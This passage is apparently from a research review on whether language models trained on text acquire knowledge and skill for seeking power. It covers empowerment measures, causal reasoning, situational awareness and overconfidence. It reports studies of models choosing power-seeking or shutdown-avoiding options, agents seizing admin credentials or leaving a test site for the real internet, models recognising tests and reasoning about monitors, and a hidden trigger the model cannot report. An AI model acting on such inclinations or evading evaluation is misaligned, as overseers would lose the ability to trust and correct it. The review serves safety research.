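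If the account holds for political text, training on text about ruthless people could make a model more ruthless in general without teaching it any particular manoeuvre. A simple change inside the network can still produce behaviour that varies with the situation. In one case, a single fixed vector made Gemma choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger, apparently because other parts of the network already responded to the trigger. However, the model could not then report having such a trigger.

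### Whether procedures need practice

*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) applies a theory of human skill, the psychologist John Anderson's ACT* (1983), to models trained on text. The theory separates facts from procedures. In Chen and Qu's summary, a procedure is a set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and people build these rules out of facts by practising. Chen and Qu infer that models trained on text cannot reliably acquire procedures, because text gives them nothing to practise.

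Cook and colleagues' results count against the strong version of this claim. Their models needed practice, but after practising some procedures, they could acquire others by reading. Training text also contains records of people carrying out procedures, such as negotiation transcripts, and predicting a negotiator's next sentence is fairly close to writing it. Reinforcement learning then gives models practice in the ordinary sense.

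Chen and Qu tested the claim on the published methods of nine well-known investors. Warren Buffett's checklist for buying a company has six steps, and the analysis ends if the company fails any of them. A model that follows the checklist should stop at the first step when asked about a drug company, because Buffett has said he does not understand the drug business well enough. If the model goes on to discuss the share price, it has misapplied the method, even if the discussion is good.

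In a pilot with 20 questions, models scored 16 points lower at reconstructing a whole method than at explaining a single principle. In a later run with 188 questions, four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, instead scored 1.6 to 4 points higher on whole methods. Chen and Qu argue that a deficit remains if one grades each step separately. On that measure, the two strongest models scored about 0.77 for reconstructing a method and 0.57 to 0.62 for applying one to a new case, although their overall reconstruction scores were above 0.9.

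The difference between 0.9 and 0.77 is weak evidence about facts and procedures, because the two scores grade the same answers in different ways, and listing the steps of a method is itself a way of stating what one knows. The fall from 0.77 to about 0.6 is better evidence, because both scores use the same measure and models applied methods less completely than they described them. But only 16 questions required an application, and different models graded different competitors. In a trial with ten questions and two cheaper models, putting the relevant source in the prompt raised overall scores by 0.03 to 0.20 but still left them 0.20 to 0.28 short of full marks, so missing knowledge explained only part of the deficit. These results are compatible with a modest gap between knowing a procedure and using it, but they don't show that practice is the only way to close it.

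Chen and Qu also propose a sharper test, which they have not yet run at scale. An investor following Buffett's checklist would reject a software company priced at $50 billion and worth about $25 billion, but would buy it if the price were $15 billion and the value $20 billion. A model that still rejects the company in the second case is repeating a memorized answer. One could test political advice similarly, by changing a famous case so that the tactic that worked would now fail.

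### Text about AI systems

The corpus also describes AI systems, often as machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

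The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. They classed one option as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. That option would serve many possible goals, for instance by letting the model gain resources or avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

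| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect that extends to scenarios the documents did not cover, while the bad examples have a small effect that does not. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 51% rate may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to seek power. Removing text about AI had a clearer effect, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat more likely to choose misaligned options.

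Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

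These figures measure the models' inclinations, not their skill. The models were too small to work as agents, and choosing a sentence about acquiring resources is much easier than acquiring them. The best-behaved model still had information about power, because many of its training documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and explained why it would not take it. Text can therefore teach a model what an AI system could gain from power while making the model less likely to choose power.

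### Longer procedures with opponents

Pangolin's task takes one step. Cook's programs take several, but the steps are fixed in advance, and Buffett's checklist is applied to companies that don't change their accounts in response. Removing a party leader is different because other people react to what the challenger does. The challenger has to sound out colleagues without exposing the plan, guess who will talk, choose a moment, and start again if the leader wins over two supporters by promoting them. A book can describe each stage, but what the challenger should say next depends on what somebody else has just said, and the leader may know the book's advice too.

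None of these studies tested whether a procedure like that transfers from text to action. An experiment could do so using an invented legislature with its own rules and a long written history. Experimenters would train one model on the history and a second on the same amount of unrelated text, and give a third the history in its prompt. Each model would then try to unseat a leader played by an adaptive opponent. Cook and colleagues' results suggest adding a fourth model that practises in other legislatures before training on the history, since their models learned little from instructions without that kind of preparation. Each model would need to play many contests, because a well-planned challenge can still fail if one colleague changes his mind.

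## Predicting the effects of one's own actions from records of other people's

A minister considering a challenge to her party leader wants to know how likely she is to win. She can learn from history books how often past challengers won, but that is a different figure, because most of them had some reason to expect victory before they challenged. An AI system that learned about leadership contests from text has the same difficulty.

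### What a model of one's own power contains

To judge what it could achieve, a system needs to know how likely each outcome is if it sets the action itself, regardless of what usually leads people to take that action. Statisticians call setting an action in this way an intervention and write the probability as P(outcome | do(action)). The ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | action), is how often the outcome occurs in cases where someone happened to take the action. A barometer's needle falls before rain, so P(rain | low reading) is high. But pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so P(rain | do(low reading)) is just the usual chance of rain.

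Empowerment turns these probabilities into a single number, the channel capacity from a system's actions to the states that follow. This is the largest average amount of information, in bits, that the later state can carry about which action the system took. Suppose the database agent has four commands, which display a table, export it, correct a record and delete a record. If the four results all differ, an observer can always work out the command from the result, and the capacity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the database instead rejects corrections and deletions with the same error message, only three distinct results remain, and the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that doesn't know about the rejections will calculate 2 bits and overestimate its power.

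Bits count outcomes without regard to what they are worth. An agent that can choose among four colour schemes for a web page has 2 bits of empowerment, while one that can only approve or block a company's entire payroll has 1. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many possible goals, each of which gives every state a reward, work out the best the agent could do for each goal from its present state *s*, and average the results:

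POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and V\* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

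If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to the better of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. By the same arithmetic, the database agent would have a power of 4/5 with four lasting results and 3/4 with three. The refusals therefore reduce its power only slightly on average over all goals. But the measure depends on which goals are included, and the reduction is far larger if the average covers only goals that require corrected records.

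Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An optimal policy always picks the action that is actually best, so the theorem assumes accurate knowledge of consequences. It doesn't explain how a system could get that knowledge from reading.

### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Channel capacity is hard to calculate when the states are web pages and the actions are pieces of text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures a related quantity called effective empowerment. This is the information the agent's actual choices carry about later states, averaged over the states it visits. An agent with administrator rights that it never uses would score low, although its channel capacity is high.

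To estimate empowerment, the researchers trained neural networks on logs of agents at work. The networks first convert text to lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same state look alike. They then score how well a later page fits the current page alone, and how well it fits the current page together with the agent's action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. On a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents lost most of their empowerment when the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting. On the grid, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

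Song and colleagues also tested agents in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, agents with more empowerment earned more reward. The researchers then changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could enter a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. (This approximation can be negative, although true information cannot.) The measure could therefore help a monitor notice when an agent gains access to something, even if nobody listed that event in advance.

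Empowerment scores can also be misleading. On one part of WebArena, an open model from Alibaba left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, and scored as highly empowered while failing its tasks. In a simulated customer-service job, small models invented invalid commands, and the measure counted the variety of resulting error messages as influence. Song and colleagues also say that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, which makes up most of politics.

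The method measures influence from outside, so it can't show whether GPT-4o foresaw what the password would do or typed it out of habit. A test of strategic awareness would also have to establish what the agent expected the password to let it do, and whether it would have looked for a password if the panel had offered nothing useful.

### Why the success rate of past challengers misleads

Suppose 200 ministers have served under various leaders, 100 with strong backing in the party and 100 with weak backing. These numbers are invented.

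| Backing | Ministers | Challenged the leader | Succeeded | Success rate among challengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Weak | 100 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 68 | 68% |

Someone who reads about all 100 challenges will find that 68% succeeded, so P(success | challenge) is 68%. If an experimenter picked ministers at random from all 200 and made them challenge, half of those chosen would have strong backing. The overall success rate, P(success | do(challenge)), would be ½ × 80% + ½ × 20%, or 50%. A minister who knows her backing is weak should expect a 20% chance of success.

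The record is misleading because backing is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether ministers challenge and whether they win. One can correct for this by calculating the success rate at each level of backing, then weighting each rate by how common that level is among all ministers, not just challengers. The 50% figure was calculated this way. The correction assumes that nothing else affects both whether ministers challenge and whether they win. If ministers also waited until the leader was ill, even 50% would be too high for a minister picked at random on an ordinary day.

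Training on text rewards a model for predicting 68%. When an account opens with a minister announcing a challenge and says nothing about her support, 68% is the best forecast of the outcome, and a model that predicted 50% would have a higher loss. The model goes wrong only if it uses the same figure to decide whether to mount a challenge of its own.

Many accounts mention the challenger's support, and from these a model can learn the 80% and 20% figures separately. It must then work out which group it belongs to, which requires self-locating knowledge. But challengers often acted on something that was never recorded, such as a private promise from the party's largest donor, and a model cannot separate the cases by a factor that the text leaves out.

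Song and colleagues' estimates have a mild form of this problem. The researchers gave their agents many different goals, but did not give those goals to the networks that estimate empowerment. An agent looking for a printer may click on "electronics" and later reach a printer's page, partly because of that click and partly because the same goal guided every later click. The networks can then overestimate the first click's effect.

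### What the record leaves out

The ministers' record was complete. Suppose instead that chroniclers wrote down all 68 successes but only half of the 32 failures. The apparent success rate would rise from 68% to 81% (68 out of 84). Knowing each challenger's backing would no longer fix the problem, because the record would show 4 successes and 8 failures for weakly backed challengers, a success rate of 33% when the true rate is 20%.

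Real archives leave out many failed leadership challenges. The winner of a contest has staff and eventually a publisher to help record it, while the loser may prefer to forget it. A minister who quietly asks ten colleagues for support and gives up when they all refuse may never be recorded as a challenger. Secrecy can also hide successes. If a leader resigns "to spend more time with his family" after a private ultimatum, a reader sees a resignation but no challenge. A model therefore can't correct for these gaps by lowering every success rate by the same amount.

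Gaps in the records can create patterns that never existed. Suppose famous and obscure challengers each win 30% of the time, but newspapers report every famous challenger and only the obscure ones who win. In the newspapers, obscure challengers always win. A model trained on this coverage could wrongly predict that obscurity improves a challenger's chances.

Victors also misreport in their memoirs which of their actions mattered. A winner may credit his timing and leave out the cabinet posts he promised. An AI system could learn the correct success rate from such accounts and still be wrong about how the winners succeeded.

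### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model trained on other people's actions can make a further error once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

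The model learns correctly that whenever the expert opened either box, the prize was in it. When the model has to choose, it has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because it always was when the expert opened box 1. The true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model has treated its own action as evidence about the world.

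The ministers' record has the same structure. Before acting, an agent that has learned from it might give itself a 50% chance of having strong backing. If it then wrote "I am challenging the leader" and treated that sentence like any other announcement in its records, it would raise that estimate to 80%, because 80 of the 100 recorded challengers had strong backing. Its forecast of success would again be 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%).

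An imitator can keep making this error despite repeated bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator counts its own choices as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it, rather than any given other machine, is the best by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). A loss divides those odds by only 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so they double even when the imitator plays the machine and loses. This imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 plays. An imitator that learned only from the payouts was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

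The words a language model produces are its actions, and the words it receives are its observations, but both enter the network as tokens. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the conversation reveals what the expert would have known. When it does not, they propose training in which the model acts and an expert shows, at each step, what the expert would have done in its place. Recordings alone cannot supply this, because if the model departs from what a nineteenth-century prime minister did, nobody can ask him what he would have done next. The researchers call learning from recordings alone an open problem and say that more recordings would not solve it.

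Reinforcement learning avoids the error on the tasks it covers, because the model acts without the expert's private information and its score depends on what happens after it acts. Developers cannot let a model learn by repeatedly losing real leadership contests, so any practice it gets in politics has to come mainly from simulations.

### Learning how to find out

The prize-or-frog expert knew something that the record omitted. Other records show people finding out what they needed to know. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn from such records how to investigate a situation for itself.

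In the simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then used what it had learned to raise the variable named by the task. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from recordings. D never affected E in these recordings, even indirectly. The network then acted in new episodes where changing D was the best way to raise E. It experimented, discovered the connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations. To succeed, the network had to intervene during the test rather than only watch.

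This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the program in Lampinen's recordings started out knowing no more than the network did. Its choices therefore revealed no hidden information that could cause self-delusion. Political text includes both kinds of record. A memoir that says "I decided that the moment had come" leaves out what the author knew, while a party whip's diary that describes forty conversations with doubtful members, and the count that followed, shows how to gather that knowledge. An agent that copied the whip could estimate its own backing, so it would not need the archive's 68%.

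Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. The model had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by altering objects and picking them up. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could solve cases in which the answer was the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

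Explanations had a stronger effect in a related experiment with smaller networks. In the training recordings, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the recordings could not show which property mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations that mentioned shape later chose objects by shape. This effect helps a learner whose books explain events correctly, but a memoir that attributes a victory to good timing when it was really won through promises would presumably mislead the learner just as effectively.

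Zečević, Willig and colleagues conjecture in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts that were already in its training text. Lampinen and colleagues reply that training text also describes experiments and their results, which are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them.

The dispute has little practical importance in familiar situations. A historian's remark that challengers without backing nearly always lose is very close to what the weakly backed minister needs to know, and a model that recited it at the right moment would advise her well. Reciting text fails in situations nobody has written about, such as getting database access approved under one company's rules.

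Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to solve a decision task across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was trained. If an agent kept winning votes on the water board as the members, voting rules and grievances changed, it could not merely be repeating patterns from its training text. The theorem does not establish whether training on text ever produces such an agent. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that optimises only its immediate result does not need to learn how its actions change the state of its environment. So a flattering letter that wins approval today is poor evidence that the agent understands what the approval will make possible.

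### Tests with agents that can intervene

Several research groups have tested agents in invented systems, so that the agents can't recite answers they have read. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents measurements of imaginary crystals whose properties affected one another through hidden equations. The agents had to predict one crystal's frequency and state which properties affected which. In systems with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it could only observe, but its account of the causes scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its predictions were correct 80% of the time and its account scored 0.80. Like someone who uses archives to forecast how often political challenges succeed, an agent can predict well in a system it leaves alone and still be wrong about what its own interference would do.

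Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of having it run its own. In systems with four variables, its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but its account of the causes got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that reading about other people's experiments is as good as doing one's own, though it comes from one small model. Agents also tended to stop too soon, leaving about half of their permitted interventions unused. Those that failed often settled on explanations that contradicted data they had already collected. Making the agent check its explanation against the data once before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

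*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse, has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. In some systems the records are confounded or filtered, much as political archives are. A remedy counts as a fix if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. The table shows how often the three leading models found a fix for five of the nine types of system.

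| Difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selection process has filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

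The figures for the two GPT models are rough, because they come from only six systems of each type, with three runs per system. Filtering the records did not prevent the agents from succeeding, since they could run experiments instead. The last row is closest to the ministers' case, since a challenge helps those with strong backing and ruins those without it. The systems in that row also had a second cause to fix, so their scores understate how well agents handle subgroups. Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups three times, but each time it left out the fix for the second cause.

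The agents struggled mostly with deciding what to try. Those that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In separate tasks where the question named the cause and effect to compare, the strongest agents made almost no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at answering causal questions but almost never repaired a failing system. An agent deciding whether to challenge a leader has the harder kind of task, because nobody will have told it to compare its prospects with those of challengers who had the same backing.

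The best agents also did little better than much simpler methods. GPT-6 Astra fixed about 53% of the systems, and a short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them fixed nearly as many. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found that an established statistical method identified causal links better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and that GPT-5.4 did about as well as random guessing. They present these results as a check on the benchmark, which is still at an early stage, rather than as an evaluation of the models.

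AI systems may make some of the same errors as people. Psychologists study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that language model agents reliably learn the rule when any one of several blocks is enough, but fail when the machine needs two blocks together. Adults, unlike young children, have the same bias. A system with this bias might read about a coup that needed both part of the army and control of the radio station, and conclude that either would have been enough. Astra's 61% on combined controls suggests that the newest models have at least partly overcome it.

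Chen and colleagues assigned each control's role at random, so knowledge from books could not help. The agents' scores therefore measure how well they experiment rather than what they learned from archives. The greenhouses also stay the same while an agent tests them, whereas a party leader can react to a challenger's first attempts to gauge support.

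## Applying general knowledge to the system's own circumstances

A minister who knows that challengers with weak backing usually lose may still challenge her leader because she has not noticed that her own backing is weak. The philosopher John Perry described this kind of gap in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper and stopped to straighten the bag in his own trolley.

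Like the man who does not realise that the burning trousers are his own, Perry had believed the right thing about the right person all along. He stopped only when he came to believe something he would express with the word "I". Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Perry called "I" essential because no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped.

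Suppose two copies of a hospital's AI agent are ordering supplies from the same list. One copy sees in the order log that some program keeps buying surgical gloves twice. It knows from its training text that duplicate agents can cause this, so it asks the IT department to suspend the program responsible, even though it is one of the duplicates and is therefore asking for its own suspension.

Knowledge about power has the same limitation. A model can learn from text that developers copy, monitor and retrain systems of its kind, but this will affect its plans only if it also concludes that this applies to it now. Copies also complicate what "I" refers to, a problem Perry did not have to consider. The hospital might close one session of the agent while the same network keeps running in twenty others, and the agent's plans might depend on what happens to the session or to the network.

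### Facts about the world and facts about oneself

Carlsmith similarly separates general information, which is about the objective world and includes how machine learning works, from self-locating information, which places the model in that world, such as which lab is training it and what the training rewards. He expects models to absorb huge amounts of general information. He is less sure about self-locating information, but still expects useful assistants to have a good deal of it by default. An assistant that keeps someone's calendar, for example, has to know the time, whose calendar it is and which tasks it can do, though coding may require less self-locating information.

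The hospital's agent would need at least five facts about itself to judge how much power it has. The table shows what the agent could learn from each possible source.

| Fact | Pretraining text | Prompt | Post-training | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it has permission to do | What such agents can usually do | Its tools and limits, if the hospital lists them | Habits suited to the training environments | Which commands work |
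| What it will remember | How earlier assistants stored information | The arrangement in this deployment | The usual arrangement for this model | Whether a note survives to the next session |
| How many copies are running | That copying is possible | The number, if the hospital gives it | Nothing reliable, since the number changes | Traces in logs and shared files |
| Who can change or stop it | How developers and customers generally do so | The names of its supervisors | Who its developer is | Little, without provoking someone |
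| Whether the setting is real | What published tests look like | A claim that may be part of a test | Signs of the tests it trained on | Inconsistencies, if the simulation has any |

Post-training can teach an agent only facts that stay fixed after training ends, and the hospital may set the spending limit months later. An agent that is wrong about such a fact will misjudge its empowerment, no matter how well it understands hospitals.

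Some plans require a system to know very little about its own situation. Carlsmith points out that a model could conclude that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will achieve its goals better if it performs well in training. An agent could likewise reason that almost any program benefits from wider permissions, and ask for them without knowing which ones it already has. But a plan that suits every system cannot exploit the specifics of one system's position, such as a manager who approves orders without reading them.

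### Why text is a poor source

In pretraining text, "I" refers to whoever wrote the passage. When a general writes "I have two divisions" in a letter, a model that took "I" to mean itself would predict the rest of the letter badly. Carlsmith imagines a sentence that addresses whichever model is predicting it and states that model's lab, architecture and server. He made up the details, and any lab that collected his text would train its own models on the same sentence, so no model could safely conclude anything about itself from it.

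Text about AI also describes earlier systems, because developers collect a model's training corpus before there are any reports on what the finished model can do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubled every seven months over six years. At that rate, the agents described in year-old text could complete tasks less than a third as long as current agents can, and more recent estimates show even faster growth.

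Post-training fills part of the gap, because developers train a model to state its name and what it is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model might accurately call itself a transformer-based language model without inspecting its own architecture. Carlsmith is wary of dismissing such statements as memorised. He thinks that if a model uses the fact that it is GPT-4 as flexibly and coherently as someone who understood it would, the default assumption should be that the model understands it too. By that standard, an agent that can say "I have no memory between sessions" should also leave itself a note before a session ends.

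### Tests of self-knowledge

Researchers usually study these abilities as situational awareness. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) attributes situational awareness to a model that knows facts about itself, draws inferences about its situation and acts on them. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. In one question, the model must choose whether it could more viably persuade someone by sending thoughtful replies or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. A smaller version, SAD-mini, has 2,904 multiple-choice questions. Its five tasks cover subjects such as facts about language models, influence and stages of deployment, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *SAD* page.

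Scores on SAD-mini have risen, though unevenly. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* page lists 61% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 67% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 56%.

Most SAD questions cover facts that are true of every chatbot. No language model can rely on beauty, for example, so a model could choose the right plan by knowing what chatbots are like and having learned to answer as one. The hospital's agent would need facts that differ between deployments of the same model, which a fixed list of questions cannot cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on SAD-mini, solved only 2 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges that Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Newer models may do better, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a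 high SAD score as proof of broader situational awareness.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and graded the quality of their evidence. It rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", a label that describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The results of the study with the best methods counted against situational awareness, while two favourable studies could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised answers. More generous scoring could have moved the rating to "weakly plausible".

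*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a wider set of tasks, some of them from SAD. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall, about the same as a group of engineers, but on self-awareness even the weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6%. The self-awareness comparison covers only two abilities, knowing which questions one can answer and recognising one's own writing, and the researchers fixed the human score for the second at 100% after a pilot. The large difference may therefore partly result from the study's design.

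Models have become noticeably better at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models and people largely agreed about which scenarios were authentic. In that work, the signs of a test included testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal language.

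OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this kind of reasoning can grow during reinforcement learning. During capabilities training of its o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. But models could recognise a test and still be wrong about who was running it or what it rewarded. OpenAI also found a few cases in ordinary use where models reasoned about graders and monitors, and the model did not show awareness that it was deployed in any of the confirmed cases. A model trained mainly on scored exercises has some reason to expect to be scored, and it can carry that expectation into real use, such as in a hospital.

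### Introspection

People can learn some things about themselves by attending to their own thoughts, without reading or experimenting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states. In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information an outside observer lacked. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

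Other researchers add an artificial signal representing some concept directly to the network and ask the model whether it notices anything. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which large models did notice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish this tampering from changes to their input text, so they may only be detecting that something is odd. In a different kind of test, models had appeared to report labels derived from their own hidden states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well.

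*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries to exclude such explanations. It counts a report as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on the internal state through an internal route, and comes from a representation of that state. The researchers changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and concluded that the changes influenced the model's reports. This is better evidence that some reports depend on the network's internal state. But even with perfect introspection, the hospital's agent could learn only about the network, such as how it is inclined to answer a rude supplier, and not about the agent's spending limit or how many copies are running.

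### Misjudging the chance of success

What an agent can do depends on its skill as well as its permissions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do. More capable models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, except within the Claude family.

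The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could solve would accept half and average 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers gave each model all its earlier results and instructed it in the prompt to learn from its failures.

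Across 512 of these sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract. Sonnet became more cautious but no better at picking out the contracts it could complete. Given their inflated estimates, all the models chose roughly as a rational, risk-averse agent would. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for these tests because a model could otherwise solve the task when it was meant to be estimating its chances. Reasoning models might therefore learn more from experience than these results suggest.

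Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 larger programming tasks, each requiring changes to about four files. After reviewing finished work, agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance on average that it was correct, while the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent reviewed work by another agent built on the same model, so it did not have to recognise the work as its own. The agents misjudged what systems like them can do, which is closer to a gap in general information than to Perry's mistake.

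Models overestimate themselves, whereas relying on old text about weaker systems should make them underestimate themselves, so most of the error probably has another source. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. That tendency can't fully explain the overestimates, because Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work had begun.

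### What miscalibration does

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In his essay on AI power-seeking, Carlsmith assumes that a system rationally trying to take over the world sees a realistic chance of success and is fairly well calibrated about its chances. He says this assumption can be relaxed. The measurements above come from programming, but if they carried over to attempts to gain power, the assumption would be false for the models tested.

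The effect depends on how much the agent loses if it fails. Suppose it gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* by failing, compared with doing nothing. A rational, risk-neutral agent should act when its chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, that threshold is 50%, so an agent that put its chance at 73% would act and expect to gain 0.46*G* on average. If its true chance was 35%, it would instead lose 0.30*G* on average.

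An agent that underestimates its chance of success can give up on tasks worth continuing. Three quarters of the way through their tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 agents estimated a 17% chance of success on average, when the true rate was 27%. If a failure lost a quarter as much as a success gained, continuing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 20%. An agent that estimated 17% would then give up, even though a true chance of 27% would justify continuing.

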